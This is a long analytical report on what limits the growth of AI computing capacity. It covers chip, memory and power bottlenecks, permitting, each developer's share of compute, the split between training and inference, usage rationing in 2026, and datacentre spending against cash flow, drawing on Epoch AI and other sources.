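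Training data could become the limit before power or chips do. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens, but the usable text on the web amounts to about 300 trillion, even counting repeated use. The study's higher figures include images, video and audio, which may be poor substitutes for text.

### Chips, packaging and memory

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic dies do the calculations. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, etching their circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the data and feed it to the logic dies at great speed, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make them in quantity. TSMC then mounts both parts side by side on a thin, very densely wired layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging.

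Each step has been short of capacity at some point. Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The American designers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were then using nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. As TSMC expanded, their share fell to 80–85% and the shortage eased.

Memory then became the bottleneck. The same four designers used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) produced in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Newer chips need more HBM. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The four companies' spending on chip components grew by $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase.

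Memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory to HBM, but a gigabyte of HBM takes up three to four times as much wafer as ordinary memory does, so the switch leaves other buyers short. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that some prices for ordinary memory rose more than 600% in 2025, and that analysts expected the shortage and higher prices to shrink the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

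Logic dies were easier to get because AI used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025, and AI chip designers who wanted more could outbid the makers of phones and laptops. That is becoming harder because the newest AI chips, including Nvidia's Rubin and Google's latest, are all made on the same 3-nanometre production lines. TSMC was using about 70% of its capacity on those lines in early 2025. By the end of the year it was running them at or above their planned limit, partly by postponing maintenance. Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps to design Google's chips, reportedly asked for more and TSMC refused.

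CNAS and Epoch AI disagree somewhat, mostly about timing, over which part is scarcest. CNAS treats logic wafers and memory as about equally tight, while Epoch AI thinks memory was the tighter limit through 2025 and expects logic to become a more serious limit later. In either case, a buyer can no longer solve the problem just by outbidding phone makers, because AI already takes most of the memory and a growing share of the best logic production lines.

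Chipmakers are slow to add capacity because a new factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and its owner loses heavily if demand disappears in the meantime. More than 20 companies made computer memory on a large scale in the 1990s, but repeated gluts have driven all but three into bankruptcy or mergers. After the pandemic, customers who feared a shortage ordered the same chips twice, and manufacturers expanded to meet demand that turned out not to exist. TSMC and the memory makers then spent less on new plant in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI demand took off.

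C. C. Wei, the head of TSMC, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. TSMC keeps some capacity for Apple and other dependable customers, even at lower prices. It has since raised its investment, and customers have booked all of a planned fab in Arizona before construction has started. But Wei said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and the head of SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

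### Power, equipment and workers

AI's power capacity has roughly doubled each year, according to Epoch AI. If it doubles again in 2026, builders will have to add about 30 gigawatts worldwide. With three quarters of that in the United States, American sites would need about 22 gigawatts that year. The country added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas-fired power a year between 2000 and 2010, its last major period of power station building.

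New power stations cannot fill the gap quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that in 2024 new American power projects waited a median of 30 months for permission to connect to the grid and took another 35 months to start operating. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) concludes that, if datacentre demand is high, these obstacles will prevent much new generation from opening by 2030. Existing gas and coal plants would generate more power instead.

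| What a builder needs | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A new American power plant connected to the grid | over 5 years | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| A grid connection for an American datacentre | 1–3 years, up to 7 in Northern Virginia | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| A large transformer | over 2 years, up to 5 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| A large gas turbine | 2–3 years or more | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
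| On-site power of any kind | 1–2 years | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| A long-distance transmission line | about 10 years | Epoch AI |
| A new chip fab | 2–4 years | CNAS |

Transformers change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then enter a building safely. Large ones are custom-made, and before the pandemic the wait for one was about a year. The transformer industry is also short of skilled workers, and many important parts come from China, so tariffs add uncertainty.

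Many developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power on site, usually with gas. This can open a datacentre a year or more sooner. xAI's Colossus site uses about 460 megawatts of turbines. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power in 2026. Google, long the most reluctant of the large companies to burn gas on site, is installing 930 megawatts of turbines at one campus.

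On-site power costs more than grid power in most places, needs spare generators in case some fail, and becomes hard to manage at several gigawatts. Turbines are also scarce. GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers, has sold its output through 2028. Most operators therefore see on-site power as a temporary source until they can connect to the grid.

Labour could also run short. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, by Patel and the forecaster Romeo Dean, bases its estimates on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site, where more than 5,000 people are working. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 417,000 workers. More realistically, adding 22 gigawatts a year, with each site taking two years to build, would keep 44 gigawatts under construction and employ about 180,000 people. That is only about 2% of America's 8 million construction workers, but it could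 be a much larger share of its 800,000 electricians because datacentres need so much electrical work. Patel and Dean think high wages can attract enough people from other jobs for the next few years.

### Permits and local consent

Permits affect almost everything in the table except the manufacture of equipment. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. An American transmission line may also need the agreement of several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list permitting, grid capacity and political opposition among the constraints tightening in the United States. They estimate that a typical American site takes 24 months to build, assuming it is in a favourable state such as Texas.

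Opposition can also come from other users of the grid. Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and two utilities objected that it would avoid paying its share of the network's costs. Generating power from gas on site can avoid the network, but it brings the pollution to the site. Google is building a gas plant for a datacentre in Texas that could emit more carbon dioxide each year than the city of San Francisco. A developer that chooses gas to avoid a delay may therefore still be delayed, because neighbours and regulators have a stronger reason to object.

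Authoritarian governments can overrule such objections more easily. In the United Arab Emirates, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical site there takes 22 months, compared with 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The Emirati figure doesn't include the effects of the war with Iran, which has disrupted ports and raised insurance costs.

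### Whether money can buy power sooner

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said the company would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Altman told Congress that AI would be "limited by the abundance of energy". Works in Progress quotes both in an article on why datacentres struggle to get connected to the grid. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also describes a severe near-term shortage of electricity.

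Patel and Dean disagree, because they estimate that power generation makes up only about 7% of a datacentre's cost. Paying twice the normal price for it would add about 7% to the total, which an owner with billions of dollars' worth of chips waiting would gladly pay to start sooner. The three largest turbine makers expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from around 100 gigawatts of turbines. If datacentre companies paid them twice as much, the extra money would cover 20 years of the makers' investment at the present rate.

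Datacentre owners can afford more turbines, but that doesn't mean anyone can deliver them in time. A hundred gigawatts of turbines over five years is 20 gigawatts a year for all customers, while AI alone may need 30 gigawatts in 2026. Turbine makers are also as wary of expanding as the memory companies, because they nearly went bankrupt when American electricity demand fell short of forecasts in the early 2000s.

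A bottleneck can persist even when removing it would take only a small share of total cost. Chip factories are also cheap by this measure. Patel and Dean calculate that Nvidia's earnings in 2025 could pay for three years of TSMC's total investment, yet logic wafers are scarce.

Developers have more alternatives when power is short than when chips are. A developer that can't get a large turbine can buy several small ones, or engines, fuel cells, solar panels and batteries. The existing grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build it for the few hours when demand is highest. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study which found room for another 76 gigawatts if datacentres would reduce their power use for 0.25% of the time, about 22 hours a year. They reckon this could cover about two years of rapid growth. A chip designer who can't get wafers from TSMC or HBM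 from the three memory makers has almost no other supplier until new factories open.

Executives have also shifted from naming power as the main constraint to naming chips. In late 2025 Microsoft named power as its main concern. By early 2026 Altman said of the bottleneck, "Right now, again, it's chips", and Wei said it was "TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption". Wei's remark is fairly credible because he was blaming his own company. CNAS, which quotes both men, has some interest in stressing the shortage because it uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China.

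Memory prices are better evidence than GPU rental prices of whether a shortage of chips or of power is holding up new datacentre capacity. Renting an H100 costs more now than it did several years ago, and GPU rental prices in general rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. But a rented GPU comes with a building and electricity, so its price would rise if either chips or power were scarce. Memory prices have also risen sharply, which suggests that datacentres have power for new chips, because otherwise memory would have piled up unsold.

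Installation times also suggest that buildings were not the main limit for everyone. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, took about three months to put new chips to work in May 2025, but only weeks by late 2025. One company is a small sample, but if the whole industry had been waiting for power, we would expect chips to sit in storage for longer.

This is good evidence that chips and memory limited total growth in 2026, while the availability of power determined where companies could build and which of them had to wait. The shortages also affect each other. A company that expects to lack power will order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. Power could well become the tighter limit again in 2027 or 2028, when new fabs start to deliver chips but many of the power plants now waiting for grid connections are still not running.

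### What a year's delay costs

To estimate the cost of delay, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt datacentre with Nvidia chips over 12 years of operation. They included construction, taxes, electricity, revenue and an estimate of the site's value at the end. In the United States, such a site is worth about $10 billion over its life. They then changed one assumption at a time.

| Change | Loss of value |
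|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Opening six months late | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan | $172 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |

A site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a year's delay postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue. The owner loses much less than that, because most of the money still arrives later. Even so, the owner should be willing to pay double the usual price of electricity throughout the site's life to open a year sooner. This supports Patel and Dean's view that companies will pay a large premium to get power quickly.

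Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that delay matters more than any other cost they considered, but the ranking depends on which changes we compare. For example, a six-month delay costs less than a doubling of electricity prices. The cost of delay in their model also rises oddly unevenly. The first six months cost $353 million, the next six $190 million and the six after that $334 million. They say the trends are more reliable than the individual figures.

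Demand matters more than any of these costs. A 5% rise in revenue would add about 8.5% to the site's value, more than making up for a year's delay. The model starts from a rental price of $10 an hour for each of Nvidia's GB200 units, and an owner who expected that price to fall sharply would have a stronger reason to avoid delay. The model probably understates how much a delay would hurt a frontier developer, because revenue per chip-hour doesn't capture the advantage of having a better AI model a year earlier.

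### The delays of 2026

Several companies got less capacity in 2026 than they had planned. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast and blamed late deliveries by outside suppliers. This is good evidence of a bottleneck, since a company that had lost interest in AI would not blame its suppliers. But the cut was only 3% of the total, and we can't tell from Microsoft's explanation whether those suppliers lacked power, equipment, workers or chips.

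Google was more clearly limited by chips. It had reportedly secured too little manufacturing capacity to meet its 2026 production targets, and industry analysts cut their forecast from 4 million chips to 3 million because of a packaging shortage. Shipments have since recovered. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. At that rate, annual shipments would be 3.2 million. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing capacity shipped doubled in three months.

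Meta kept some older datacentres in use for longer than it had intended because the memory shortage meant it couldn't buy new servers fast enough. This reduces the immediate harm from a shortage but uses more electricity for the same work.

Total capacity grew 2.6-fold despite these delays. Companies fell short of their own plans, which had become extremely ambitious, but supply kept growing at nearly its earlier pace. Whether that pace continues depends partly on how long the next round of projects takes.

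### Longer waits and slower growth

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, since they would lose enormous sums if it failed. They are more likely to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next. But each step takes longer to build than the last.

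| A developer's investment in compute | What it has to obtain | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rented GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | its own GPUs | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | a datacentre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | a very large datacentre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | a major upgrade to a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | a new fab | 4–5 years |

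Epoch AI estimated from these figures that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

Waiting times for new datacentres slow the growth of capacity only while they are getting longer. If every datacentre took three years and companies ordered 2.5 times as much capacity each year, finished capacity would also grow 2.5-fold a year, three years behind the orders. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. If the wait lengthens by a year over that period, the increase takes three and a half years, and growth falls to 1.9-fold a year. If the wait lengthens by only four months, which Epoch AI considers plausible, growth falls to about 2.25-fold a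 year.

By this calculation OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars about two years late. Epoch AI's delay is five years because the extra waits accumulate in its extrapolation, as they might if investors insisted on seeing the results of each step before paying for the next. So far investors haven't insisted on this, and OpenAI and its partners have signed contracts for far more capacity than they have finished, before anyone could know what it would earn.

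Companies can also shorten the waits. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although a site of that size normally took one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have raised the money, and they can open a large campus one building at a time. Patel and Dean suggest making whole computing halls in factories and shipping them to the site.

Growth has sped up since Epoch AI predicted a slowdown. By November 2026, it estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The prediction could still hold, because Epoch AI expected the longest waits to come with investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, which require new chip factories, and developers are only now reaching that scale. They can still expand for a while by outbidding other users of existing chips, but how much the world's supply grows through 2027 depends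 mostly on factories that chipmakers started building before 2026.

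## How compute is divided between building models and running them

Very little of the world's AI computing goes into training the best models. OpenAI used about 11% of the capacity operating at the end of 2025. Roughly half of its compute that year went to research and training, and in 2024 its final training runs took only a tenth of the research and training budget. If that share held in 2025, the runs that produced OpenAI's released models used about half a percent of the world's capacity. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, took 246 million chip-hours, which 16 million H100-equivalents could supply in about 15 hours. Total capacity is therefore a poor guide to what limits the best models, because their developers could make a training run many times larger without new datacentres if they took chips from other uses.

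### The leading developers' share

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute. In September, it published estimates for five developers that included all the compute they used for research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
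| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The figure for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company has disclosed that its datacentres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the number of chips from that power. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and does 2.5 times as much calculation. The 1.9 gigawatts would therefore run 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling,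 which gives 1.74 million. It also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, using market rents for chips, and got 1.64 million.

Anthropic's figure is less certain because the estimate of its power, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had reasons to make a rival look small. By that estimate, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power, yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips could explain part of the difference, as could capacity that arrived late in the year. If the spending ratio is the better guide, Anthropic had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, and the three companies' share falls only slightly, to 19–26%.

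The 20–30% range comes mainly from uncertainty about the world total, because Epoch AI has to guess how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were already running. The three companies in the table had about 3.5 million between them, which is 22% of the total if 16 million were running and 30% if 12 million were. The same uncertainty affects Epoch AI's statement that all five developers together probably had less than half of the world's compute. By the September estimates, they had 38% if chips take three months to install and 51% if they take six.

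The three companies' share also depends on which chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI can't redirect to research. Epoch AI leaves these chips out, and estimated in May that counting such arrangements could add up to about 5 percentage points to the three companies' share. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Google expects just over half of its compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, and both companies use a lot to choose advertisements, posts and videos. The rest of the world's capacity probably goes to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and systems for images, biology and robotics.

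### How long the leaders can outgrow the industry

OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A company can keep growing faster than its industry only while other users still have chips to give up. Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share after t years is then

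share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two companies' share of the world's AI compute would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. If the world total instead grows 2.6-fold a year, as it has recently, their share would double in 1.6 years. Starting from the end of 2025, they would then be using every AI chip in the world by the autumn of 2029.

The leading AI developers won't get all of the industry's chips, because Google and Meta are unlikely to give up all of theirs. The leaders' compute growth should therefore slow towards the industry's rate well before that point. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year has ten times as much after 20 months, while at 2.6-fold a year this takes 29 months. Epoch AI similarly expects no sudden stop, because chips will keep improving and developers can do research with a fixed amount of compute. It also warns that long contracts already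 cover much of the compute the leaders could still acquire.

Buying out another user can be expensive. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If the money paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, nearly three times the $2 that Epoch AI used to estimate the cost of Grok 4. The real premium is smaller because the deal includes part of Colossus 2. xAI had carried out the largest known training run, yet it chose to rent a whole site to a competitor, so a shortage of chips was probably not what was holding its models back at that point.

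### Final runs, experiments and customers

Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, up from $433 million for all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts the increase over a year earlier at 382%. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 billion would rent about 2.3 million H100-equivalents for the quarter, almost twice what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably got fewer, because about half of the money went on short-term deals at higher prices.

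A bill of this kind covers both building models and running them. The table shows what is known about how it is split. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports, and those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from documents they published before selling shares in January 2026.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Inference | Share for research and training |
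|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI's inference figure for 2024 is its reported $6.8 billion cloud bill minus spending on research and training. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference spending from a reported 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies $2.7 billion of costs. Epoch AI treats all of those costs as compute, so the estimate is more of an upper limit. It calls the Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative".

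The final training run accounts for a minority of the research compute budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. They divide the training compute of each model a company released by the speed the chips probably achieved to get chip-hours, then multiply by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They compare the total with the company's spending on research compute in a period ending one quarter earlier, because a company pays for a model some months before releasing it. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released.

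These percentages are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up a large part of MiniMax's total, and its training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%. Denain and Wu also give two different ranges for how efficiently chips run in reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, and the lower range would raise the estimated cost of the final runs. Finally, the percentages are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of calculations is probably higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If final runs used chips twice as efficiently as the rest of OpenAI's research, their 9.6% of the spending would have bought about 18% of the calculations. These uncertainties don't change the finding that most research compute goes to something other than the final run.

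In 2024, OpenAI could have doubled its spending on final training runs, and so made its largest run bigger, by cutting the rest of its research budget by about 11%. Presumably it judged that the experiments were worth more. A shortage of compute could still have held OpenAI back, since more compute would have allowed bigger runs without reducing the number of experiments. But that shortage would have left ideas untested, which outsiders can't see by counting gigawatts of datacentre capacity.

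A company that is behind may need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude on a large scale. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu rightly conclude little from three companies.

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of OpenAI's compute used for inference rose from about a quarter to about half. Its spending on research compute also rose, by around 60%, so growth in use does not seem to have displaced research, at least up to the end of 2025.

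### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

To assess whether the other half, the chips that serve customers, can keep up with demand, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world's best chips could produce if they did nothing but run Kimi K2.6. This model has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The estimate covers the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, arranged in racks of 72. Together they make up about 40% of the world's AI compute.

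A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, it reads the prompt, processing all the tokens at once. The rack has to move the model's parameters, 500 gigabytes in compressed form, from memory to the processors, which takes 0.9 milliseconds. It can then use them on every token. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the calculation takes about 1 millisecond per user. With 100 users, the rack spends 100 milliseconds calculating and about 1 moving data, so the speed of calculation limits this stage.

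When the model writes, by contrast, each new token depends on the one before, so the rack must move all 500 gigabytes of parameters again for every token, along with its stored notes on each user's text so far. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, moving the parameters takes 868 milliseconds, and moving the notes adds about half a millisecond per user. The calculation takes at most half a millisecond per user. With 100 users, moving data takes 918 milliseconds and calculating takes at most 50. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves out of memory, is therefore the limit, and the processors are idle most of the time.

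Operators have two obvious remedies. They can serve many users together, so that one trip to memory helps all of them, and they can use the idle processors to read the next group's prompts while the current answers are being written. With B users, the time for a group in milliseconds is then

the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The first expression is the time for calculation and the second is the time for data movement. They are equal at about 870 users. Adding users raises the rack's total output up to that point, after which it only makes everyone wait longer. Where memory is the limit, having a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them in one pass also raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

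In theory, a GB200 rack can generate more than 600,000 tokens a second this way. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 measured runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated speed in calculation and only 30% in moving data, which lowers the figure to 400,000. The figure for all the racks together depends heavily on prompt length.

| Prompt length | Typical use | Output tokens per second, all racks |
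|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | general questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | an average request from a coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | a long agent session | 500 million |

Making a prompt 16 times as long cuts output 40-fold. The model processes each token in relation to all the tokens before it, so the compute needed to read a text grows faster than the text's length. Agents therefore strain capacity much more than chatbots do, because their prompts include long records of what they have done so far.

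The estimate assumes that servers process each request from scratch. In practice, a server can often reuse computation from an agent's previous step, so real capacity for agents may be higher. It could also be lower, because developers use about half of their chips for research and the largest closed models probably need more compute to run than Kimi K2.6.

### Whether demand has outrun supply

Ordinary traffic at the end of 2025 would not have used up this capacity. Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second, but most were probably in prompts, so it may have been generating only about 130 million a second. The newsletter Exponential View estimates that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, including prompts. The chips in the calculation could have handled all of that with a trillion-parameter model if the prompts were short or of medium length.

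Heavy use by programmers could exceed capacity. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and nearly half of those surveyed in 2025 used AI daily. If all the daily users matched Meta's average, they would need about 200 million tokens a second. If they all reached Apple's limit, they would need about 4 billion, compared with a capacity of 500 million at the longest prompt length.

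Epoch AI estimates that supply grows 3.4-fold a year if model size stays constant, while demand grows about tenfold. The ratio of demand to supply would then grow 2.9-fold each year. Even at the low end of the estimate for programmers, demand would have passed the capacity for long agent sessions by about autumn 2026.

The tenfold figure warrants some caution, however. It counts the tokens that Google and other providers actually processed, which can't exceed their capacity. If the traffic served grew tenfold while capacity for one fixed model grew 3.4-fold, then providers had spare chips, or the average model came to need less compute per token, or both. The figure is good evidence that people want far more tokens every year, but weaker evidence that a growing number want tokens from the largest models at today's prices and can't get them. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know the mix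 of small and large models behind these totals.

Computing capacity for agents has also grown faster than the usual measure, the H100-equivalent, suggests. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that an H100-equivalent counts only a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so Google's latest chip counts as 2.3 H100s regardless of its memory. Epoch AI combined chip sales with an index of inference performance to get its November 2026 figure of 4.6-fold yearly growth in agentic capacity, compared with 2.6-fold for compute. If capacity grew at that rate and demand grew tenfold a year, demand would outgrow supply by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9, which would delay a shortage but not prevent it.

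### Rationing in 2026

Customers noticed the shortage in the spring. In late March, some of Claude's heaviest users reported reaching their five-hour limit within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowance faster at busy times. It also stopped them from running outside tools such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a flat-rate subscription. Palazzolo reported that they would have to buy extra capacity instead. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how Claude thinks in its coding tool. OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding assistant was surging. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI wanted the chips for programmers.

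Usage limits alone are poor evidence of a physical shortage, because they also depend on how a company charges. Lennart Heim, who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider about ten times as much, while a subscriber pays the same $20 a month either way. An agent that works around the clock on such a plan would lose its provider money even if chips were plentiful. Heim thought companies could clear the shortage by raising prices but preferred limits, so that everybody could still use the product. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand, but demand depends on price.

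The prices companies paid for compute are more convincing evidence. GPU rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending $5 billion on short-term compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's share prospectus, which says this compute cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The spending helped turn a profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to show a profit, so Anthropic must have badly wanted the chips.

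Most of this suggests that a shortage of compute limited how much existing models could be used. Customers wanted more than the companies could supply. Anthropic earned most of its revenue from charging for tokens, so buying expensive compute to serve customers would make commercial sense even if it added nothing to the next model. The shortage did not stop new models from appearing either, since OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 during it, in April.

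Running models for customers could limit capability in two ways. First, a provider that makes its model think less saves compute but gives customers worse answers, so they get less capability than the developer can show in a test. Second, serving customers competes with research for the same chips. If Anthropic had moved a quarter of its 2025 research compute to customers, it could have served about 38% more of them, but its later models would have been somewhat weaker. Heim points out that demand for inference peaks while people are awake, whereas training runs continuously. A developer that cuts customers' allowances at busy hours is partly choosing to protect its research.

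### When running a model helps to build one

The accounting distinction between training and inference is out of date. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task, which uses chips in the same way as answering a customer. Denain and Wu count generated training data as research, although a model produces it by ordinary inference. Heim therefore prefers to separate compute for research and development from compute for serving customers, whether the chips are running training or inference.

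The line between building models and running them is hard to draw when developers use their own models for research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Running these agents is technically inference, but it contributes to making the next model. As such use grows, a shortage of inference capacity also limits research.

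Running many copies of a model can also produce results that one copy could not. One example is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, announced in September 2026. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century. Credit is disputed, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

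Running more agents on a problem raises the chance that at least one solves it. If each agent has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the crucial step, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents finds it is 86%. Real agents are not independent, since they can share discoveries and repeat one another's mistakes. In mathematics, a proof checker can identify the successful attempt, which can then help train a later model.

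OpenAI's search may have needed little hardware. If each agent wrote 35 tokens a second, the lowest speed Epoch AI considers acceptable to users, together they would have written 350,000 a second. A rack running a model like Kimi K2.6 with very long prompts can generate about 10,000 tokens a second, so 34 racks would have been enough. Over 88 hours, those racks would supply the equivalent of about 540,000 H100-hours, or 0.2% of the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI's model probably needed much more compute than Kimi K2.6, but even if it needed 20 times as much, the search would have used less than 5% of Grok 4's training compute.

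One search on that scale hardly needs a new datacentre, but a company that tackled many hard problems this way would soon use a noticeable share of its compute. At the higher figure, all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could have run about 1,400 such searches in a year, with nothing left for customers or training. Inference capacity would then limit how many discoveries the company could make with the same model.

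## Whether spending on datacentres can keep growing

Datacentre spending will probably keep rising through 2027, but it can't keep growing at its recent pace for long after that unless AI revenue reaches trillions of dollars a year. Until 2026 the largest companies could pay for it with cash from their own businesses. Now they spend more than that cash, so compute growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders.

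### Spending overtakes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business generates before it invests anything, and free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared capital expenditure with operating cash flow at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, fitting exponential trends to their quarterly filings from the spring of 2023 to early 2026. Capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend at a different date moved the crossing to between the second and fourth quarters.

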